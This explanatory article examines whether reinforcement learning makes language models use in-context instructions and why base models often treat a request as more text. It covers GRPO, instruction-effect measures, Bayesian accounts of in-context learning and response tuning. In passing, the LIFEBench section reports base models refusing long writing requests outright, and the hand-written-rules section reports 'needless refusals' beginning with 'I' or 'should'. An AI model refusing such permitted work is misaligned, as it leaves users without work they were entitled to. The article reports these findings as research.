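# Does reinforcement learning teach language models to use instructions in the prompt, and why do base models often ignore them?

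## Base models, reinforcement learning and the use of an instruction

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by drawing one piece after another. People direct it mainly through the prompt, which is the text they give it to continue. A prompt often contains an in-context instruction, which is a request, rule or constraint in ordinary words, such as "write a story" or "answer in one sentence". An instruction that describes how the answer will be scored is called a stated objective. A base model, which has been trained only on raw text, often continues as if the instruction were simply more text, while a model that has been trained further with rewards usually carries the instruction out. Researchers disagree about why, and about how much of the difference is due to the rewards.

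In a clear example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the researchers asked two OpenAI models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, produced three more writing assignments in French, including one for a story about a young man's adventure in a distant era. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human-written replies and then on rewards, wrote the story. The researchers chose the prompt to bring out this difference but did not choose among the outputs, so the example doesn't show how common the behaviour is. In a second example, GPT-3 responded to a question about computer code with four multiple-choice options and no answer, though the researchers note that it does answer that question about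 half the time.

### Three kinds of training

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In next-token training, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that each token that really came next becomes more probable. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training pushes up as

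$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ are the tokens of a text, $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A base model is a model that has had this training and no fine-tuning on replies or rewards. Nothing in the formula marks out instructions as special. An instruction affects the output only so far as it makes some continuations more probable than others, and Srivastava and Aggarwal put much of the trouble that such models have with complicated requests down to this gap between predicting a document and satisfying a user.

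Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training formula as pretraining, but the model learns to predict example replies to prompts, token by token. Developers usually wrap the user's text and the reply in a chat template, which is a set of fixed markers. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, explains that after this training the markers are enough to make the model answer.

In outcome-reward reinforcement learning (outcome-reward RL), the model writes its own answers instead of imitating example replies. A grader, which can be a program or another model, scores each whole answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Unlike an example reply, the score doesn't show the model what to write; it only ranks answers the model has already written. When the grader is a program that can check the answer, the method is also called reinforcement learning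 with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a simple grader that gives 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer and −1 if it does not.

### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Suppose the prompt is "Name the capital of Australia in one word", and the grader gives 1 to a correct one-word answer and 0 to anything else. The model writes a group of four answers:

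| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | +1.73 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 0 | −0.58 |
| Sydney | 0 | −0.58 |
| Name the capital of Austria in one word. | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. GRPO computes an advantage for each answer $i$ by subtracting the group mean from its reward $r_i$ and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

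$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, within limits on how far a single update can go. The full sentence naming Canberra gets the same negative advantage as the wrong city, because the advantage depends only on the reward. If two of the four answers had earned a 1, the advantages would have been +1 for those two and −1 for the others, so an answer that earns a 1 gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers do.

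When all four answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) set a small minimum value for it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from a prompt it always gets right or always gets wrong. *DAPO* discards the groups of answers to such prompts and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers.

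GRPO cannot reinforce following an instruction if none of the sampled answers follow it. If a model follows an instruction one time in a hundred, a group of four answers has about a 4% chance of containing at least one that follows it, while a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, has about a 47% chance. GRPO also never compares an answer written with the instruction against one written without it, because all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether rewards nonetheless make a model depend more on the instruction.

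### Where a training run starts

Papers on reinforcement learning use "base model" in two senses, and the difference can change what a result means. Sometimes the phrase means a model trained only to predict text. Sometimes it means whatever model the run began from, for which "starting checkpoint" is the safer term. In *DAPO* the two coincide. The run began from Qwen2.5-32B, a pre-trained model, and raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from near 0% to 50%. In *DeepSeekMath* they come apart, since the reinforcement learning there began from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which had already been through instruction tuning. A gain over that checkpoint reveals little about how a text-only model treats a request. (Even "text-only" is a loose description when the pre-training text itself includes instructions paired with replies.)

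Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 and tested it with a task description alone (zero-shot), with one worked example added (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit, typically ten to a hundred (few-shot). Examples often improved its scores substantially. Translating Romanian into English, GPT-3 scored 19.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from the description alone, and 38.6 with one example. From English into French, one example added only about three points, and a verbal description did help in a test of removing stray symbols from words, so GPT-3 could use some instructions. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT using supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, then reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human rankings of outputs. Human raters preferred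 its outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prefix of examples to help it. But the raters also preferred the model with supervised fine-tuning alone to GPT-3 with its prefix. Supervised fine-tuning therefore produced part of the improvement, and comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Measuring the use of an instruction

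A model may score higher after training because it has become better at the task, whatever the prompt contains, so a higher score does not show that it makes more use of the instruction. Two measures test this more directly. The instruction effect is the model's score with the instruction in the prompt minus its score without it. The opposite-instruction contrast is how often the model shows a behaviour when instructed to, minus how often it shows that behaviour when instructed to do the reverse.

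Take some invented figures. The behaviour is answering in a single sentence, and the table gives the percentage of answers that do so.

| Model | No instruction | "Answer in one sentence" | "Answer in several paragraphs" | Instruction effect | Opposite-instruction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30 | 42 | 38 | 12 | 4 |
| After RL | 35 | 90 | 5 | 55 | 85 |
| Change | | | | +43 | +81 |

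The starting checkpoint has an instruction effect of 12 points, but only 4 of those points depended on what the instruction asked for. The other 8 came from having an extra line in the prompt, perhaps because the line made the text look more like a quiz. Even asking for several paragraphs raised the share of one-sentence answers from 30% to 38%.

The contrast removes this disturbance, which is why it is the stronger measure. Let $b$ be the rate of the behaviour with no instruction, $g$ the change that any added line would cause, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ the changes due to the content of the instruction and of its reverse. If these simply add up, then

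$$\text{instruction effect} = (b + g + m_+) - b = g + m_+,$$

$$\text{contrast} = (b + g + m_+) - (b + g + m_-) = m_+ - m_-.$$

The term $g$ remains in the first and cancels in the second. How well it cancels depends on how closely the two instructions match, so they should be similar in length, position and phrasing. Percentages also don't add up neatly near 0 or 100, so some analyses use log-odds, which are $\log(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$.

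InstructGPT's own evaluation contains the material for a real contrast, although the researchers did not present it as one. They gave each model about 5,000 sentence openings to complete, with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, or with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic classifier then scored the completions for toxicity. These are average scores and not frequencies, but the subtraction works the same way. For the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, it gives:

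| Model | Respectful | No instruction | Offensive | Offensive minus respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.052 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.199 | 0.211 | 0.256 | 0.057 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.205 | 0.228 | 0.427 | 0.222 |

The contrast is about four times as large in the last row as in the first. The respectful instruction lowered the toxicity of the reward-trained model by just 0.023, so a study that tried only that instruction would have found almost no effect. The table does not show how much of the growth in the contrast came from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning barely changes the contrast, but the model in the middle row is not the one from which reinforcement learning started. Ouyang and colleagues trained the middle-row model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, whereas the starting checkpoint had 2 passes with some pre-training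 text mixed in, and its contrast does not appear in the table. The growth also depends on model size. Among the models with 1.3 billion parameters, the contrast was 0.039 for GPT-3 and only 0.056 after reinforcement learning.

A positive contrast also doesn't prove that the model is following the instruction. The offensive instruction contains the word "offensive", and text that follows such a word may tend to be ruder even if the model doesn't treat the sentence as a request. This effect could fully explain GPT-3's contrast of 0.052.

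### Three failures that look alike

Three different faults can keep a model from doing what the prompt asks, but they can all produce the same low score, and the output seldom shows which one occurred.

The content of the instruction may have no effect on the model's replies. In that case, adding, removing or reversing the instruction changes the probabilities of the possible replies no more than adding an unrelated line would.

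Alternatively, an instruction may make the obedient reply more likely, but still less likely than some other continuation. Suppose it raises the probability of the obedient reply from 0.001 to 0.05, while a list of further assignments keeps a probability of 0.6. The reply's log-odds (with natural logarithms) rise a lot, from about −6.9 to −2.9, but a person who reads a handful of outputs will probably see only the list. GPT-3's response to the frog prompt seems to be a failure of this kind. The new assignments were in French, they asked for stories, and two of them involved distant times or time travel, so the request clearly influenced the text even though GPT-3 didn't carry it out. Response ranking can detect such an influence by testing whether the model gives the reply paired with an instruction a higher probability than a good reply to some other instruction. A model can pass this test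 even if it never writes the right reply without examples in the prompt.

The remaining possibility is that the model attempts the task but lacks the ability to complete it. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when it fixed the number of sentences in a summary. A strict grader would give a list of ten films with the wrong dates zero, the same score as an unrelated paragraph. One way to check for inability is to see whether the model can do the task when prompted with something other than the instruction, such as an example. One example nearly doubled GPT-3's score on Romanian translation with no change to the weights, which means that much of the shortfall with the verbal description alone cannot have been due to an inability to translate.

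## Why a base model may continue an instruction instead of obeying it

The usual explanation for why base models ignore instructions is that they predict how documents continue, and many documents contain an instruction with no reply after it. The training documents come mostly from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes Dolma, the three-trillion-token dataset used to train the first OLMo models, 85.3% of which comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. On a web page, the sentence "Write a recipe for tiramisu." might be one item in a list of exercises for a cookery class, followed by another exercise. It might open a forum thread where people comment or make jokes. The page might also end there, followed in the training data by an unrelated page. Recipes tend to begin with a title and a list of ingredients, and seldom with an instruction to write one. On this account,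 a base model that continues the sentence with another exercise has made a reasonable prediction.

### The tiramisu calculation

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that only three types of document contain the tiramisu sentence. The chance that a recipe comes next is an average over the three types, weighted by how probable each type is given the prompt:

$$P(\text{recipe} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{recipe} \mid d, \text{prompt}).$$

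| Document type $d$ | Weight, instruction alone | Chance that a recipe follows | Factor from two worked pairs | Weight with the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of exercises | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Forum thread | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.21 |
| Page of requests with replies | 0.10 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.69 |

With the instruction alone, the chance is 0.012 + 0.060 + 0.090, or about 16%. More than half of that comes from the least probable type of document.

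Putting two worked question-and-answer pairs before the instruction changes the weights, because such pairs are far more common on a page of requests with replies than in a list of exercises. The factors in the table show how much more common. Multiplying the old weights by these factors gives 0.60, 1.20 and 4.00, and dividing by their sum, 5.80, gives the new weights. The chance of a recipe rises to about 66%, although the model itself has not changed. The pairs don't need to mention desserts, because they only need to make it probable that a reply comes after a request.

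If each pair counts as separate evidence, one pair multiplies the weights by 1, 2 and about 6.3. The chance of a recipe is then 38% after one pair and 82% after three. More pairs can never raise it above 90%, because even on a page of requests with replies, the recipe is missing one time in ten.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea mathematically. In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt, with no change to the weights. The paper assumes that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as being a short biography, which governs how the text continues. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction then has the same form as the tiramisu calculation, with an integral over concepts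 in place of the sum.

In their example, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but this prompt goes from a nationality straight to another name, which makes it very improbable text. The difficulty is showing that a model can still infer the right concept despite these unnatural transitions.

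For a prompt $S_n$ with $n$ examples and a test item $x$, Xie and colleagues compare each wrong concept $\theta$ with the right one, $\theta^*$, through the average log-ratio per example:

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}.$$

The examples multiply the weight of $\theta$, relative to $\theta^*$, by $\exp(n\, r_n(\theta))$. If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, that weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added. (In the tiramisu case, two pairs cut the exercise list's weight by a factor of 40 relative to the page of replies, so $r$ is about −1.8.) The theorem is that the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one, in the limit of many examples, provided the tokens inside each example give more information about the concept than is lost at the joins between examples. Longer examples therefore help, as do more examples.

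To test this, the researchers generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. They trained small networks on the text and then gave them prompts with 0 to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. When the training text came from only one concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed when they replaced the structured text with random transitions between tokens, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text.

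That last failure matters for instructions because no training document contains the request for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. A model can obey that request only by learning the general pattern of a request followed by its reply and applying it to new requests. Xie and colleagues suggest that models might recombine familiar parts in this way, but their theorem assumes that the concept was in the training data.

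The theorem also covers only prompts that contain examples. A bare instruction is a single piece of evidence, with no repeated pattern from which to infer the concept, so the tiramisu calculation extends the theory by applying it to instructions. Real models don't update exactly as Bayes' rule requires, either. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports later work in which transformers came close to Bayesian predictions, but *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert estimates, cites evidence that they violate the martingale property. This property requires a model's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more item drawn from its own forecast. The calculation therefore indicates the direction in which examples push a base model, but is a poor guide to the size of the push.

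### Instructions and examples compared

If the account is right, examples should help a base model most when the prompt alone leaves it unclear whether an answer comes next, and less when an answer would normally follow, as it does after a school mathematics problem. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for base models across a wide range of sizes on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 outputs contained the right answer.

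| Base model | Parameters | Solved with no examples (%) | Solved with eight examples (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 86.50 | 83.25 | −3.25 |
| SmolLM-3B | 3 billion | 86.50 | 93.25 | +6.75 |
| Llama-3B | 3 billion | 56.71 | 73.92 | +17.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 97.65 | 92.95 | −4.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 97.72 | 96.21 | −1.51 |
| Llama3-70B | 70 billion | 90.82 | 95.37 | +4.55 |
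| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 96.59 | 97.12 | +0.53 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1 trillion | 98.86 | 97.88 | −0.98 |

Examples helped four of the eight models and slightly hurt the other four. The effect did not vary consistently with model size, but all three Qwen models did worse with examples and both Llama models did better. A loss from examples is compatible with the theory. Xie and colleagues also found one in some of their artificial settings, and suggested that the unnatural joins between examples lower accuracy until there are enough examples.

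These scores are weak evidence of obedience, though. Munjal and colleagues made each base model branch into 20 different openings, then used a small separate model to pick out the first final answer and ignore everything after it. A base model that solves the problem and then invents three more therefore still gets full marks. The researchers also tested clinical calculations, where one example raised the scores of six of the eight models (Kimi-K2 went from 76.22% to 89.40%). Those results appear to contain a copying error, because the figures for Qwen3-0.6B with an example are identical to those for Qwen3-8B without one in all seven categories of question.

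On a narrow task, a base model has few chances to produce the wrong kind of continuation, and the gap between base and tuned models can be small. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models at assigning users' messages to categories without examples. In each of six matched pairs, the instruction-tuned model beat its base version, by 0.012 to 0.095 in aggregate score. Tuning still helped more than a moderate increase in size. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.632, while the base model Qwen2.5-7B, with more than twice the parameters, scored 0.600.

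For less familiar requests, some researchers do not rely on the instruction alone. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses three worked examples to get a base model to draw random samples, on the ground that base models do not reliably follow instructions without them. In a related test, the base model was given one example and had to describe the target distribution. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, its description came within 0.10 of the target on three of five tasks and within 0.20 on all five. The tuned model came within 0.10 on all five.

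Examples in the prompt don't always get a base model to follow an instruction, either. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models write to a requested length, gave examples to four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They still stopped early or refused outright, and they did worse than their tuned counterparts when asked for 8,192 words. A few examples can show a model that a reply comes next, but they can't give it practice at writing very long replies.

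Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for the difference inside the models. They presented about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through either ten examples or an instruction. For each form, they found the 20 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that contributed most to the right answer. They added up the heads' average outputs to make a "function vector" for the task. To test whether this vector carried the information needed to do the task, they inserted it into the model's internal state while the model processed a prompt that did not explain the task, and checked whether the model did it.

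The models used mostly different attention heads for instructions and examples, with only 7 of the 20 shared in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors from instructions worked much better in models with post-training than in base models. The researchers tracked this across the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 family. Vectors from examples worked even in the base model. Vectors from instructions were weaker there, improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on human preferences, and hardly changed in the final stage, reinforcement learning with outcome rewards.

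Davidson and colleagues also inserted the trained models' instruction vectors into the matching base models. Three base models then came close to the trained models' accuracy, though the Llama-3.2 models gained almost nothing. Where the transfer worked, the base model could do the task when the vector specified it instead of a written instruction, which broadly fits the document account. But the vectors came only from prompts on which the model had already succeeded, and the tasks had very short answers, so the study does not measure how often a base model obeys a request like the one for tiramisu.

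### Why a stated objective is harder still

Suppose the prompt adds a scoring rule: "The reply earns a point for each ingredient it names and loses a point for each sentence after the fifth." Scoring rules appear in exam handbooks and competition notices, where the next line is usually another rule or a deadline. The answers are mostly in other documents, so a base model's training data contains few examples of a rule followed by an answer written to satisfy it.

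The rule also doesn't directly instruct the model to list ingredients in at most five sentences, so the model has to infer that such a list would score well. Suppose that 16% of continuations are replies of any kind, that the rule influences 30% of those replies, and that half of the influenced replies adopt the behaviour that scores best. Then 0.16 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 2.4%, of continuations adopt that behaviour. Adding ordinary question-and-answer pairs to the prompt could raise the share of replies to 66%, which would bring the product to about 10%. Raising the other two figures would require examples in which each reply visibly fits its own scoring rule.

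Scored answers convey an objective to a model more easily than a stated rule does, because they show what scores well. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, repeatedly gave GPT-4.1 its own earlier attempts at an arithmetic puzzle with a numerical reward for each, and its success rate rose as the record grew. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, put eight scored answers in the prompt and measured how the probability of each one changed. Across five models and four tasks, the rank correlation between an answer's score and its gain in log-probability was between 0.44 and 0.74. When they shuffled the scores among the answers, the correlation fell to about zero, so the models' outputs depended on which score went with which answer. GPT-4.1 and all five of these models had been through post-training, so neither result shows that a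 base model can use a score in its prompt, let alone a rule stated in words.

### Larger and newer base models

However, many recent base models do carry out plain requests. Munjal and colleagues found that base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K without examples in the prompt, by 90.82% to 58.15% for Llama3-70B. The comparison favours the base models because their 20 attempts were deliberately varied, while the tuned models' 20 attempts were sampled at a setting that makes them nearly identical. Still, a base model that solves more than 95% of problems without an example is clearly not treating every question as the start of a list of questions.

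This is consistent with the document account, in which obedience depends on what the training text contains. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, but notes that no one can rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the output of other language models. Chatbot output often includes the request that prompted it, and some developers also deliberately add instruction data to pre-training. If such text moved the tiramisu weights to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, the chance of a recipe would be about 50% with no examples. The refusals in *LIFEBench* also fit this account, since "I can't write that much" is more typical of a chatbot than of a web page.

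If this account is right, then of two base models of equal size, the one trained on more request-and-reply text should obey more often. Both should do better on common requests than on unusual constraints, and an older base model should depend more on examples. Size should also matter if larger models can recognise a type of document from weaker cues. In Xie and colleagues' artificial experiments, accuracy with the smallest vocabulary rose from 60.2% with 4 layers to 84.7% with 16. They stress that accuracy improved even between the 12-layer and 16-layer networks, which predicted the training text equally well, but the difference was 3.5 points and the error ranges overlap.

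This account is weak because it can fit almost any result after the fact. If a base model obeys, researchers can say its training data contained enough replies, and if it doesn't, they can say the data contained too few. Testing the account requires counting the relevant documents, but most developers do not publish their data. Barolo points out that even companies that release a model's weights usually keep the training text private. The OLMo models are an exception, so researchers could run the test on them.

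### Starting checkpoints that are already instruction-tuned

If adding an instruction to the prompt has no effect on a starting checkpoint that was already instruction-tuned, the document account cannot explain why. Supervised fine-tuning has shown such a model thousands of requests with replies, and the chat template marks where the reply begins. In the tiramisu calculation, nearly all the weight would already be on the third type of document.

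Tuned models sometimes ignore instructions while replying in the normal way. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) used the chat template to ask instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, to choose an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions. On a reading test for middle-school students, the smallest model still chose the correct option for 95.72% of the questions it got right under the normal instruction, compared with 4.15% for the largest. The scoring method allowed no reply other than an option, so the smallest model ignored the instruction because its tendency to pick the right answer outweighed it, not because it failed to reply.

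Adding examples to the prompt can help test whether a model fails to follow an instruction because it is unsure what type of document it is continuing. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compares results with and without examples for 20 instruction-tuned models on simple, self-contained directives. Three examples increased the share of acceptable outputs in 12 of the models, but the gains were small and followed no consistent pattern by model size. Among the Qwen models, those with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters improved, while those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not.

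## The view that training brings out an ability the base model already has

A base model may connect instructions with their replies but never write those replies, because it gives some other kind of text a higher probability. If so, the model has little left to learn about what instructions mean. Training only has to make replies in general more probable, and the connection the model formed during pre-training then determines which reply it writes. The document-prediction account explains why a base model fails to reply, and this view adds that training contributes little.

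The best-known form of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people. They had turned a base model into a capable assistant using about a thousand carefully chosen instructions with replies, a dataset named LIMA. But a thousand pairs could still teach a model to connect requests with replies, so later researchers removed more and more of that teaching to see which abilities remained.

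### Response ranking

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, began by testing whether the connection exists before any tuning. Take two instructions at random, each with a good reply. A model $p_\theta$ passes the response-ranking test on the first instruction if

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction}),$$

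where response′ is the good reply to the other instruction. A model that took no account of the instruction would pass half the time, since chance alone would decide which of the two replies it found more probable. On pairs from Alpaca, a large instruction dataset, the base model Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time. After instruction tuning on LIMA it passed 77.4% of the time. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning turned both models into assistants without improving their ranking of replies.

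Training could make a model with this ranking follow the instruction without teaching it anything about that instruction, even if the good replies start out very improbable. In an invented example, the prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe, and training multiplies the weight of every good reply by 1,000, whatever its topic.

| Continuation | Probability before | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
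| A tiramisu recipe | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.498 |
| A poem about the sea | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Another exercise | 0.6 | 1 | 0.299 |
| Anything else | 0.399 | 1 | 0.199 |

In symbols, if $x$ is the instruction, $y$ a continuation and $w(y)$ a factor that does not depend on $x$, then

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, w(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, w(y')}.$$

The recipe was 100 times as probable as the poem before training and still is afterwards, because training multiplied both probabilities by the same factor. The model now writes the recipe about half the time, although the training contained no information about which reply belongs to which request.

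The test is fairly easy to pass, though. A recipe for tiramisu shares many words with a request for one, so a model could rank it above a poem merely because it matches the topic of the request. The same model might well rank the recipe first even if the prompt said "Do not give me a recipe for tiramisu." Response ranking therefore shows that the instruction affects the probabilities, but we would have to compare opposite instructions to show that the effect depends on the instruction's meaning. The test can also understate what a model has learned. It compares the probabilities of whole replies, and each additional token multiplies a reply's probability by a factor below one, so a long correct reply can rank below a short irrelevant one.

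### Training on replies without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues then fine-tuned the two base models on the 1,030 replies in LIMA with the instructions deleted, a method called response tuning. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of user requests, where a language model judge chose between each response-tuned model's answer and that of the same base model fine-tuned on both the instructions and the replies. The benchmark corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, and a win rate of 50% would mean that the two models were equally good. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the comparisons, while the base model without fine-tuning won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

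The researchers checked two ways the model might have picked up information about the instructions. The chat template contained the words "user" and "assistant", which might suggest a conversation. Replacing them with "A" and "B" lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%. Some replies also began by restating the question, which would show the model part of the instruction. GPT-4 identified 99 such replies and rewrote them without the restatement. Trained on the new set, OLMo had a win rate of 43.3%, almost the same as before. OLMo's result is also unlikely to come from instruction data in its pre-training text, since its developers did not deliberately include any.

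In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently obtained much the same result with newer models and human raters. They trained four base models from the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral families on the replies from three datasets, without the instructions. On average across the datasets, raters judged 84% of the answers from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma acceptable and 90% of those from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. These two models won 37.6% and 40.0% of comparisons against counterparts trained on pairs of instructions and replies. Without the training, the base models rarely gave a valid answer.

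An and colleagues also added refusals to the training replies, without the dangerous requests. Each refusal explained which safety policy ruled the request out. The trained models refused many unsafe requests and kept refusals of harmless ones within an acceptable range, though they needed more refusal examples than models trained on request-reply pairs to reach similar rates. If response tuning only made a fixed style of reply more likely, the models should have refused harmless and harmful requests alike. The result is better evidence than response ranking that the base model responds to the content of a request, because training had made both refusing and helping probable, and the request determined which one occurred.

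### Narrow tasks and three hand-written rules

The calculation with a common factor assumes that training favours all good replies equally. Hewitt and colleagues tested models for which that assumption doesn't hold, by fine-tuning on pairs from a single narrow task. If training simply makes replies like those in the training data more probable, a model trained only on poems should write poems whatever the request. It usually didn't do so; when asked how the US states got their names, for example, the poetry-tuned Llama gave a prose explanation.

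| What Llama-2-7B received | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model (%) | Same for OLMo-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Replies without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4 | not tested |

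Models trained on chess games were the exception and answered almost every request with a chess game. The researchers suggest this may be because nearly all games open with one of a few moves. The mathematics-tuned model used the notation of its training problems when a request resembled them. On other requests it gave an ordinary answer, then often added four hash signs and a whole number, which is how its training solutions ended.

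To find out how simple the change from base model to assistant could be, Hewitt and colleagues dispensed with training and wrote three rules by hand. At each step the rules give every token $w$ a score $r(w)$, and the combined model chooses its next token from

$$p_{\text{new}}(w \mid \text{text so far}) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid \text{text so far})\, e^{r(w)}.$$

The first rule raises the score of the token that ends the reply, in proportion to the reply's length so far. The increase is 3 after 50 tokens, which multiplies the token's weight by about 20, and 6 after 100 tokens, which multiplies it by about 400. This stops the model from running on indefinitely.

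The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It lowers the score of "I" by 5, which divides its weight by about 150, and that of "should" by 6, because the base model tended to begin needless refusals with such words. It also lowers the scores of the chat template's symbols and slightly raises those of line breaks, list markers and exclamation marks.

The last rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token that has already appeared, which divides its weight by about 4.5. The paper describes this penalty as covering the reply so far, but the code printed with it appears to count tokens from the user's marker onward. If so, the penalty also makes the model less likely to repeat the instruction, a common failure in base models.

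These rules can change a reply because Hewitt and colleagues always took the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.40 at the start of a reply and "The" 0.10, with every other token lower. It begins with "I". If the rule reduces the weight of "I" to 0.003, the model begins with "The" instead, which can change the rest of the reply. Removing any one rule cut the win rate sharply, to 10.4% without the ending rule, 16.3% without the changes to the 15 tokens and 14.3% without the repetition penalty.

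The rules contain no information about what a particular instruction asks for, so the relevance of an answer about kickball must come from the base model. This is therefore the purest demonstration of the view, but its results are modest. The combined model lost about three in four comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the paper's three sample answers, the one about kickball, really good.

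### Prompting a base model into an assistant

Other evidence comes from changing only the prompt, rather than the weights or the probabilities. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how far tuning shifts a model's choices. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, answer 1,000 requests, and at every position in its answers they checked which token the base model ranked first, given the same text so far. The base model's first choice matched the tuned model's in 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three in 92.2%. The tokens that shifted most were mainly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals. The two models mostly agreed on the tokens that carried the facts.

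This comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because at each position it continues an answer that the tuned model has already begun. In a 200-token reply, the remaining 22.3% is still about 45 tokens, and a different choice at the first of them can turn an answer into another question. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a weak chess program that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. It may still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change, and how. Their rules address that objection by showing that some useful changes are simple.

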